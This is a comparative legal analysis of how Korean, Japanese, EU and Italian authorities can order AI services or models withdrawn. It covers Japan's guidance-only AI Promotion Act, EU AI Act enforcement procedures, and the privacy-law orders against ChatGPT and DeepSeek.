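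None of the published proposals would change the order power itself. Park describes a list of amendments that the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which sets the direction of AI policy, gave MSIT to make. They concern whom the Act protects, how it divides duties among developers, distributors and business users, how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its AI, and the rules on transparency. Park is a member of the council and chaired a committee whose earlier draft served as a model for the list, so he is well informed about it but not neutral about its merits.

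Some of these changes would still affect what MSIT could order, because it can act only against violations of existing duties. If the Act protected everyone a system affects, and not only its users, a developer could violate Article 34 by endangering people who had never used its product, and MSIT could then order it to stop. Other proposals would narrow what MSIT could order. The council wants the lower-level rules to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. Article 32 would then be the only safety duty for such models, and models below 10^26 FLOPs would have none.

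An earlier set of amendments, which took effect on 21 July 2026, did not address this matter. They concern people with poor access to AI and the purchase of AI by public bodies, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

The simplest way to close the gap would be to add a sentence to Article 40 allowing the ministry to temporarily suspend a system covered by Article 32 if it posed a grave and immediate danger, whether or not its developer had broken the Act. Industry would resist this change, and after two years of complaints about investigations, the ministry has shown no wish for such a power.

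## Japan's guidance without a power to order

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives no authority the power to order a model off the market. In the English version from Japanese Law Translation, the Act provides for no orders, licences, recalls or penalties. If officials thought a frontier model was dangerous, they could investigate and ask the developer to act, but the developer could decline. A government panel outlined a bill in November 2026 that would change this, but parliament has not yet passed it.

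### What Articles 7 and 16 allow

Article 16 ("Research and Study") directs the government to collect information on trends in AI, to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and to consider what to do about them. Based on the results, the government gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

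Those last words are the only part of the Act that might contain a power to order, but a general phrase at the end of a list of mild measures is a weak basis for one. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, a government lawyer could argue that halting it was the necessary measure. However, Japanese authorities need a basis in law before they impose duties on a particular company, and a court would expect that basis to state what the authority may order and when, neither of which Article 16 specifies.

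The conditions for giving guidance are correspondingly loose, and the government does not have to show that a developer has broken a rule. Under Article 16, guidance can follow from the analysis of harmful cases, but also from trends and "other research and studies", so the government could probably approach a developer about a capability that had only appeared in tests. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a member of a working group reviewing the Act objected that the article presupposes an infringement that has already happened. That is true only of the analysis of harmful cases.

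Under Article 7, businesses that develop or provide products and services using AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while research institutes and citizens need only endeavour to cooperate. The law firm Hogan Lovells' newsletter *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls the responsibilities of businesses non-binding. That is slightly imprecise, because "must" does express a duty, though nobody can enforce it. How much cooperation the duty requires is also unclear. A company that answered every question, attended every meeting and explained why it was keeping its model online could reasonably claim to have cooperated.

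Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and the government issued them in December 2025. The study group that prepared the law wanted the guidelines to follow the Hiroshima AI Process, according to *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), the summary of its interim report. The G7 countries agreed the Process in 2023 as a set of voluntary rules, under which developers should not deploy advanced systems that pose substantial risks to safety. A developer that followed these rules would hold back or withdraw a model it could not make safe. But the decision would be the developer's, because Article 13 gives officials no means of enforcing the guidelines.

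### Guidance and orders

Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, Japanese Law Translation) contains the general rules on both administrative guidance and orders. In administrative guidance, an authority uses guidance, recommendations, advice or similar acts to seek a certain action from specified persons without exercising legal power over them. An order to withdraw a product would be an "adverse disposition", which directly imposes duties on someone or limits their rights. An authority normally has to hold a hearing or let the company explain itself in writing before it makes such an order.

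Guidance requires no such step. An official could phone a developer an hour after learning of an attack and ask it to switch the model off. The official would have to make clear what the request was for and who was responsible for it, and would normally have to put this in writing if the developer asked. If the company cooperates, this is the fastest procedure in the three jurisdictions.

Under Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, following guidance is voluntary, and officials must not treat anyone "disadvantageously" for declining. A ministry therefore could not retaliate against a developer by holding up an unrelated application. It could still stop buying a model it considered dangerous, because its reason would be the danger, not the refusal. Under Article 34, officials who cannot or do not intend to use their power to grant or refuse permits must not force compliance with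 guidance by hinting that they might.

The courts began enforcing such limits before the statute existed. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the mayor of Musashino, a city in Tokyo, who had refused to supply water to a condominium builder that ignored the city's guidance.

Article 32 does not protect a company that refuses to answer officials' questions about its safeguards, because Article 3 excludes guidance that officials give expressly to collect information they need for their duties. But the AI Promotion Act provides no penalty for refusing to answer, which limits how much this exclusion helps the government.

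### Whether the government may name a company

Public naming is the sanction commentators most often associate with the Act, but they disagree about whether the Act provides for it. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says the government may disclose the name of a business that violates its obligations. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, writes that policy discussions considered naming uncooperative businesses, but that there is no formal mechanism for doing so.

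Oh-Ebashi's account fits the Act's text better. No article mentions publishing names, although many Japanese statutes expressly allow the government to name companies that ignore a recommendation. The closest wording is in Article 16, under which the government is to "provide information" to businesses and other people. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* describes this as "announcement to business operators and citizens", which sounds more public, but the outline is a summary, not the law.

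Article 16 probably allows a warning that includes a name. If a chatbot were giving users' passwords to criminals, people would need to know which chatbot. Naming a developer merely because it had refused a request would be much harder to defend, since that looks like the disadvantage that Article 32 prohibits. The government would also have to be careful about its facts. In 2003 the Tokyo High Court ordered the state to compensate radish sprout growers because the health ministry had made an ambiguous announcement linking their product to a food poisoning outbreak.

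### Why companies usually comply

The argument for guidance is that companies rarely refuse it. Fiveable, a study-guide website, describes compliance as nearly universal because companies want good relations with their regulators, Japanese business culture treats compliance as responsible conduct, and a refusal may bring closer scrutiny or slower permits. This claim is a textbook generalisation, not a count of cases, and it fits some industries much better than others. A bank that refuses its regulator's guidance will later need that regulator's approval, but a developer does not need a licence to offer a frontier model in Japan, so a ministry has little to withhold.

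Developers do have other reasons to stay on good terms with the Japanese government. They want to sell to Japanese banks and government agencies, which would notice a public quarrel about safety, and they want to influence the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave evidence to the working group on 11 November, alongside three Japanese companies, and a developer lobbying over its future duties would be unwise to ignore a request. Guidance may also achieve more with a cooperative company than an order would, because officials can ask for a stronger filter or a delayed release without first proving that anyone has broken the law.

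However, the working group's outline of 18 November recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with government surveys under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The outline does not identify the businesses or the surveys. Answering a survey is a much smaller burden than withdrawing a main product, so if some companies would not do even that, the government can hardly count on them to withdraw a model voluntarily.

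The lack of a power to order is a bigger problem in an emergency. The government can send a request within an hour, but if the developer refuses or does not reply, the Act provides no second step. The government could ask again or look for a power in another statute. A foreign developer may also find it easier to delay responding to a Japanese request, particularly if its own government disagrees about the danger.

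### The request to X about Grok

In January 2026 a foreign company was slow to answer Japan's government about Grok, the AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had found that they could make Grok, which was available on Musk's social network X, produce sexualised images of real women and of minors.

The Cabinet Office asked X Corp to make immediate improvements. It also sent the company written questions about its safeguards against deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said X had not responded. She promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters'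 *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

One of those options was guidance based on the AI Promotion Act, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. The Cabinet Office evidently regarded its January request as less formal than guidance, but the distinction has little legal substance because the Administrative Procedure Act defines guidance broadly enough to cover that request too. Guidance under Article 16 would have drawn more attention and let officials invoke the duty to cooperate, but X could have declined it just as freely.

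On 14 January xAI announced that it had stopped Grok users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it had blocked the generation of such images in places "where it's illegal". Japan deserves little credit for these changes. The announcement came two days before Onoda spoke, while Britain and Canada were pursuing their own inquiries and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, as Reuters' *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports. A block that applies only where the images are illegal does little for a country that relies on voluntary requests, and because xAI did not identify the places it meant, it is unclear whether the block applied in Japan.

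X's reply to the Cabinet Office, if it sent one, does not appear to be public, and the government is not known to have followed up with guidance under Article 16. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether guidance works. It does show that a large foreign company could leave a request unanswered long enough for a minister to complain publicly, and that her next step under the Act would have been another request. In July, the communications ministry issued formal recommendations to X, Google and others over duties to publish information, but it did so under a different statute, the Information Distribution Platform Act (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026)).

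### The plan to add binding powers

The government deliberately left the power to issue orders out of the Act. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for legislating: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about it. The government wanted to deal with the risks without discouraging innovation, so it left most of them to the criminal code and the laws on particular industries. The study group behind the Act had already recommended that the government keep examining whether future risks required further measures.

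A working group of seven, chaired by Shishido Joji of the University of Tokyo, first met on 28 October 2026 to consider the risk that misuse or unexpected behaviour of highly capable AI could gravely harm life and safety. Its members found that the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others. One asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm was merely likely. Others raised the issues of emergency orders and open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

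Two days later, officials presented a first draft. They divided AI by capability and its risks by type, and found a strong need for binding law in only one of the four combinations, highly capable AI with certain specific risks. For providers in that category, they proposed a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations and, where necessary, orders with penalties. The orders would be mainly for companies that refused to discuss a problem after it occurred, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Kyodo report.

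The more detailed outline of 18 November covers only risks of serious social disruption, either from misuse, such as cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, or from AI that behaves in unexpected ways. The rules would apply to any service that was capable enough to play a central part in such harm and had a certain amount of use in Japan, wherever its provider was based. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

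The outline gives the government's reasons: these dangers have grown since the start of 2026, California and the EU already impose duties on developers, and some businesses would not cooperate with its surveys. The government argues that when serious harm has happened or threatens to happen, officials must be able to get information quickly enough to decide what to do. This is a good case for compulsory reporting, because a government that cannot find out what a model did cannot judge whether to ask for its withdrawal. The outline offers less support for a power to issue orders. The Japanese government is not known to have asked any developer to take a frontier model offline, so no developer is known to have refused. The better argument for the power is that the first refusal might come in the middle of an attack, when it would be too late to legislate.

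The outline also rejects regulating the development or use of AI as such, and leaves other risks to existing laws and guidelines. Penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company with inadequate safety measures would be punished only if it then defied the government. The outline is inconsistent about what counts as defiance. Its list of contents attaches penalties to breaches of reporting duties and orders, while its discussion of principle mentions companies that ignore a recommendation. A recommendation that companies could be punished for ignoring would no longer be guidance in the ordinary sense.

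Developers disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported binding duties for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and against any duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It also wanted incident reporting to focus on cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more concerned that the rules would burden only domestic companies if foreign services escaped them. Each position suits the company that took it, but SB Intuitions identified a real difficulty that some of the group's members had also raised.

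On 27 November the panel outlined the bill, which would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government plans to finish the text early and submit it to parliament. Only *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site, gives figures for the penalties, which are fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey an order and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reports that the bill provides for on-site inspections. If its figures are right, the maximum fine would be about thirty times Korea's.

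Even with those penalties, it is unclear whether the new power would let the government stop a model. The November 18 outline provides for orders about "safety measures" but does not mention suspension, withdrawal or recall, and its five items do not include the emergency orders that members had raised. If only a shutdown would make a model safe, the government would face the same dispute as in Korea over whether a duty to take safety measures can require withdrawal. The drafters could settle this by listing a temporary halt to the service among the measures an order may impose.

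## Stopping the product instead of the model

The bill that a Japanese panel outlined in November 2026 would regulate companies that provide AI services. Authorities in Italy and South Korea have already acted against services such as chatbots and apps, but not against the underlying models.

When a regulator closes a chatbot in one country, people there lose access to its website and app, but the model keeps running in other companies' products. Closing the chatbot is enough to deal with a fault in the product, such as a missing age check, but it does much less if the model itself can break into a hospital's network.

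Closing a product also withdraws the model when a developer offers a new model only inside its own chatbot. A single order can also stop both when the legal fault lies in how the developer made the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that an authority might order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. If the developer hosts the model, erasing it would also stop every product built on it.

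### Which authority supervises which product

The EU divides supervision of AI systems between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed this division through a new Article 75 of the AI Act. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or another company in its group, developed both. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a Danish start-up's legal assistant built on one of Anthropic's models.

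The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. National authorities still supervise some systems even where one company makes both the model and the system, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. If OpenAI sold software for running a power grid, a national authority would supervise the software and the Commission would supervise the model.

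A national authority that suspects that ChatGPT does not comply with the Act can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If one model caused the same danger in products from forty companies, removing all forty products could require decisions by several authorities, whereas a request to restrict the model would go to a single provider.

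### From a breach to a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the basic procedure for dangerous systems, which has applied since 2 August 2026. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to do so, or less if the authority or another applicable EU law sets a shorter deadline.

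If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict supply on its national market, or withdraw or recall the system there, and it notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days where the system breaches the Act's ban on certain practices, the measure counts as justified and authorities in the other member states must take appropriate measures too.

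The AI Office has these and other powers over the systems it supervises. The new Article 75a gives it the powers in Article 16(3) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include keeping a product off the market, withdrawing or recalling it immediately, and "rendering it inoperable". Article 75 confirms that the Office can remove a system from a country's market, because it requires the Office to notify the national authority before deciding to withdraw or recall one.

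In an ordinary case, the Office investigates, sends the company its preliminary findings and then adopts a non-compliance decision under Article 75c. The decision can order the company to take the necessary measures within a reasonable period. If the company offers commitments instead, the Office can make them binding and close the case.

A company that ignores a corrective order or breaks a binding commitment can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a prohibited practice, it can be fined up to 7% of turnover. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day of delay. The phrase is badly drafted, but it must refer to average daily turnover, because a daily penalty of 5% of annual turnover would add up to the whole year's turnover in twenty days.

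A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so the Office could charge it up to €5 million a day for keeping a forbidden chatbot online. At that rate, the total would equal the maximum one-off fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

Authorities currently have few rules to enforce with these powers against an ordinary chatbot. The requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. Until then, the most important rules are the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, which require providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark the content it generates.

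### Acting before a hearing

Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office act quickly, although they do not mention interim measures. The Office can use its market surveillance powers "even before starting an investigation". The hearing rules of the 2019 regulation also apply, so in urgent cases the Office can order a chatbot offline first and hear the company afterwards.

The result would resemble an interim measure, though the legal condition is stricter. An interim order against a model's provider needs only prima facie evidence of a breach. Corrective action under the 2019 regulation requires a finding by the authority, so the Office would have to make one first, however quickly it acted.

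The Office has the better argument if a company objects that such an order bypasses Article 75c, which requires preliminary findings before a non-compliance decision. The company could cite recital 33 of the amending law, under which the Office may not use a general power to escape the limits on a more specific one. But the same recital names the measures in Article 16(3) as a general power that the Office may rely on. The Office would still have to follow the Article 75c procedure before imposing a fine for the underlying breach.

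If no other effective means can eliminate a serious risk, the Office can also require the removal of online content that refers to the product or, if that fails, require internet companies to restrict access to the website. The drafters were thinking of websites that advertise dangerous goods. A chatbot's website both advertises and delivers the product, so a court would have to decide how well the power fits, but the wording gives the Office a reasonable basis for asking an app store or internet provider to help.

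| | Powers over a company's own AI product | Powers over its model under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Breach of a rule on AI systems | "Necessary and appropriate"; probably no breach needed |
| Form | Order | Request, with a fine for refusal |
| Maximum fine for refusal | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Daily penalty | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No clear power |
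| Broken commitment | Fine and daily penalty | No express fine |
| On-site inspection | Yes, with police help if the company obstructs it | None in Articles 90 to 93 |
| What stops | One product | The model in every product, if the provider hosts it |

The product powers are stronger than the model powers against a company that refuses to comply, but they cover less of the danger. The Commission has both kinds of power over a company such as OpenAI, so it could order ChatGPT offline for a breach and separately request that the company withdraw the model.

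### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Privacy law offers a faster way to stop a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot serve people without processing their personal data, which their account details and questions usually contain. An authority that forbids this processing therefore forbids the service in effect, even if it does not order a shutdown.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It ordered a temporary limitation on ChatGPT's processing of data about people in Italy, under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's findings that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for using the data in training and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced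 inaccurate statements about individuals. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

The order named ChatGPT, so it did not cover other products that used OpenAI's models. Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. An Italian programmer also soon launched PizzaGPT, a substitute that used OpenAI's models through the API.

Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the terms the authority announced on 12 April for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, ask users their age, change its stated legal basis for training and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to plan a stronger system of age checks and run an information campaign in the Italian media. The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reports that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

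A national authority with no power over models took ChatGPT offline in its country and got OpenAI to make changes within a month. But OpenAI could meet every condition for restoring the service without making the model less capable.

The same route is now narrower. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report a data breach, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. In *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), PPC Land expects the ruling to affect how authorities across Europe handle cross-border AI cases.

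Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cases against it. OpenAI had no such establishment in March 2023, but since 2024 its Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users. Another authority can act alone in exceptional circumstances, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. Italy's authority could probably halt ChatGPT again in an emergency, but a longer halt would require action by the Irish authority or the European Data Protection Board.

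### DeepSeek in Italy and Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its app worldwide in January 2025. The Garante asked it for information on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records this exchange and the order it issued the day after DeepSeek's reply.

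The order imposed an immediate, "definitive" limitation on DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy. The authority found that DeepSeek had answered its questions inadequately, published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, failed to specify the legal basis for its processing, stored data in China without the required safeguards and appointed no EU representative. Disobeying the order could bring fines and a criminal penalty.

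The app was already gone from Italian stores before this order, so accounts that credit the order with removing it are wrong. On the day of the order, the authority found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in.

DeepSeek's website was apparently still serving Italians at the end of the year. On 16 December 2025 Italy's competition authority closed a separate consumer protection case against the company. Its decision (AGCM, 2025) accepts a commitment to show warnings in Italian about false answers, and Italian terms of use to anyone with an Italian internet address. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that a longer warning was already visible on the site in Italian in January. The competition authority was thus negotiating the text that Italian users would see, even though the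 Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data and does not appear to have lifted its order.

The contrast with ChatGPT is mostly due to differences between the two companies. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied and had no offices outside China. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so even if its website had been completely blocked, Italians could still have run the models themselves or used them through another company.

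Korea's halt was milder and achieved its aim. The Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The commission only advised these users not to enter personal information. In the AI Act's terms, this was close to a withdrawal without a recall.

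In April the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the contents of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. DeepSeek told the commission that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek secure a legal basis for transfers abroad and delete the prompts it had already sent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

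The Asia Business Daily quotes an official as saying that DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads if it carried out the recommendations. The newspaper's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days, although DeepSeek had only partly accepted the recommendations. The suspension limited the number of new users while officials examined the app, and was never meant to protect existing users.

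### Orders under other Japanese laws

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives the government no power to issue orders, but several other statutes do. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information is the closest to the law used in the Italian cases. Under it, the Personal Information Protection Commission can recommend that a company stop mishandling personal data, and can order it to stop if it refuses and serious harm to people's rights is imminent. In urgent cases, the commission can issue an order without recommending first. The Act also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in order to serve them.

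The commission could use such an order to halt a chatbot if the service could not run without handling data unlawfully. So far it has preferred to issue warnings. In June 2023 it cautioned OpenAI against collecting sensitive data, such as medical histories, without consent. In February 2025 it alerted the public that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, but both services stayed online.

The Consumer Safety Act fills gaps between the laws on particular industries. After a serious accident, or an event that could easily have caused one, the government can recommend that a business make a product or service safer, and can then order it to do so. It can also ban the supply of dangerous goods for up to six months if more accidents are imminent. A chatbot is more naturally a service than a good, so the order to make it safer fits better than the ban. The government might issue such an order if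 people were poisoned after following a chatbot's advice on mixing cleaning products. The Act protects consumers from the things they use, so it would be a poor basis for acting against a chatbot that helped a criminal attack a power station.

Japan's cyber defence legislation of May 2025 is closer to that case. It lets specially designated police officers order the administrator of a computer involved in an attack to delete the program responsible or take other protective steps. The officers can also take those steps themselves. They can use these powers only when there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property, and they normally need approval from an independent commission.

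This power applies to the attacking computer. If an AI agent sends malicious traffic from its developer's servers, the police could order the developer to stop that agent. If a criminal copies attack code from a chatbot and runs it on another machine, the police could act against that machine but would have much less basis for acting against the chatbot.

Japan's export law controls technology leaving the country, but most frontier models are developed elsewhere. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, people in Japan need a licence to give controlled technology to recipients abroad. The government could use the Act to keep a Japanese developer from sending a model's weights overseas if the model contained controlled weapons technology, but not to stop an American company from serving customers in Japan. The licensing rules also exempt technology supplied in order to make it public,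 which might cover the publication of open weights.

The Japanese government can also restrict what some customers install. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act, operators of essential services such as banking and electricity must notify the government before they install certain critical equipment, which can include software. If the equipment could expose the service to sabotage from abroad, the responsible minister can recommend changes and then order them. This could keep an AI system out of a power company's control room without stopping others from using it.

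### A dangerous model that breaks no privacy or product rule

Suppose a hosted chatbot can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent or breaking into a water company's control systems. Its developer handles personal data lawfully, tells users they are talking to AI and marks the chatbot's output as AI-generated.

The AI Office could begin an Article 79 evaluation because the chatbot presents a risk to health and safety, but it would find no breach of the rules on systems. Helping with weapons is not on the Act's list of prohibited practices, and a general chatbot is not a high-risk system just because someone can misuse it. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), confirms that the procedure covers only high-risk systems, prohibited systems and risky systems that break the transparency rules.

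Under Article 82 of the Act, the authority can require a company to remove the risk from a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The AI Office could try to get round this by using the 2019 market surveillance regulation, but would probably fail. Article 19 of that regulation requires authorities to ensure that products presenting a serious risk are taken off the market, and does not mention a breach. Because the AI Act applies the regulation to AI systems, the Office could argue that a chatbot that gives out nerve agent instructions is such a product. However, the AI Act's Article 82 would have little purpose if authorities could already remove any compliant system they found dangerous, and a court would probably treat Article 82 as the more specific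 rule.

Finding a small breach would not help much either. If the chatbot failed to mark its output, the Office could open a case and demand a correction, but the developer could comply by adding the mark. A privacy authority could halt the chatbot over a real privacy fault, and the delay might be useful, but it would have to let the service return once the developer fixed the fault. If the authority continued the halt because of the weapons risk, the developer could challenge it for using its power for a purpose the law does not allow. In Japan, the police could act against an attack in progress, but none of the other orders clearly fits a chatbot that has so far only shown dangerous capabilities.

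In the EU, that leaves the Commission's powers over the model. But the July amendment does contain a product rule about a dangerous ability. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from supplying a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The AI Office can order a system without those safeguards off the market, because their absence is itself the breach. The EU legislature could write a similar prohibition for systems that help with chemical weapons or attacks on water supplies, but it has not.

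## Models that have not yet been released

The European Commission's powers over models and its powers over products both depend on supply to the EU market. A developer that is still testing a model, or using it only internally, may not have supplied it to anyone.

Governments could control such a model by requiring approval before release, by forbidding a particular release, or by regulating the developer's own use of it. Under an approval system, nobody may release a model until an authority agrees, so a slow authority delays the release. The EU treats new medicines this way. If an authority can only forbid a release, the developer may go ahead unless the authority stops it, so the authority has to notice the danger and gather its evidence before the launch date. Rules on internal use cover what the developer does with the model on its own servers, even if it never plans a release.

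None of the three jurisdictions requires companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The closest equivalent in the EU is the conformity assessment that high-risk systems will need from December 2027, but it does not cover models, and many providers will carry it out themselves. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, companies must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. Under the AI Act, they have two weeks from the day the model meets the computation threshold or they learn that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its release, but the company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

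Korean operators that submit their safety results to the Ministry of Science and ICT do not have to wait for a response before releasing a model. They can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact. This confirmation determines what duties they have, but not whether they may sell the system. Japan's AI Promotion Act requires neither notification nor approval before release.

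### What the AI Act exempts before release

A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. A launch limited to the United States does not count, but early access for a few European customers probably does, because the definition sets no minimum number of users. If a developer lets a bank in Frankfurt use a new model for its business in March, the model is probably on the market from March, even if the public cannot use it until June.

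Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions for work done before a model is released. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads this exemption narrowly, using a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled laboratory experiments and work on a product. One of his examples of research is a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. He concedes that the comparison has limits, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale. Whether or not scale matters, a frontier model built for sale would not qualify, even while only researchers were using it.

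Article 2(8) matters more to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because it exempts research, testing and development, including commercial work, on a model that is not yet on the market or in service. Recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that this includes "product-oriented" testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the same limit appears in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

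The exemption for testing is hard to reconcile with the duties on systemic-risk models. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers must assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with "the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission has also accepted that some duties, such as documenting training and testing, relate to the development stage.

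The exemption and the duties are consistent if the duties take effect at release but also cover earlier work. A provider that releases a model in September would then have to show that it had assessed the risks during training in the spring. If it could not, it would be in breach from September. On this reading, the European Commission cannot enforce the duties before release, and they never take effect for a model that is not released. The Commission's guidelines might support a broader reading, but the Commission acknowledges that they are not legally binding.

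### The Code's commitment not to proceed

Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have promised more than the Act clearly requires. In the measures that Pistillo quotes, they commit to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to continue developing, supplying or using the model only if they have determined that those risks are acceptable.

A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable, or expects them to become so, must address them before it proceeds. It can keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it if it is already there. It must also add safeguards where needed and repeat the assessment. Because the commitment covers development and use, it could require a company to pause a training run or stop its own staff from using a model.

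The Code's weakness is that signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to their own test results and then report to the AI Office. The Office can object that the criteria are too lax, but the Code does not require its approval for a release. Signatories do not have to send their full report on a model until they release it, so officials might first see the detailed reasoning on launch day.

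Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. If a signatory released a model after judging its risks unacceptable, the Commission could not fine it just for breaking the Code. But the signatory's own finding would be strong evidence that it had failed to reduce the risks as Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

### Whether the Commission could forbid a release

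Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli said that the Commission could restrict a model's availability on the European market "in extreme cases", Agence Europe reported. She did not say whether that included a model that nobody in Europe could use yet.

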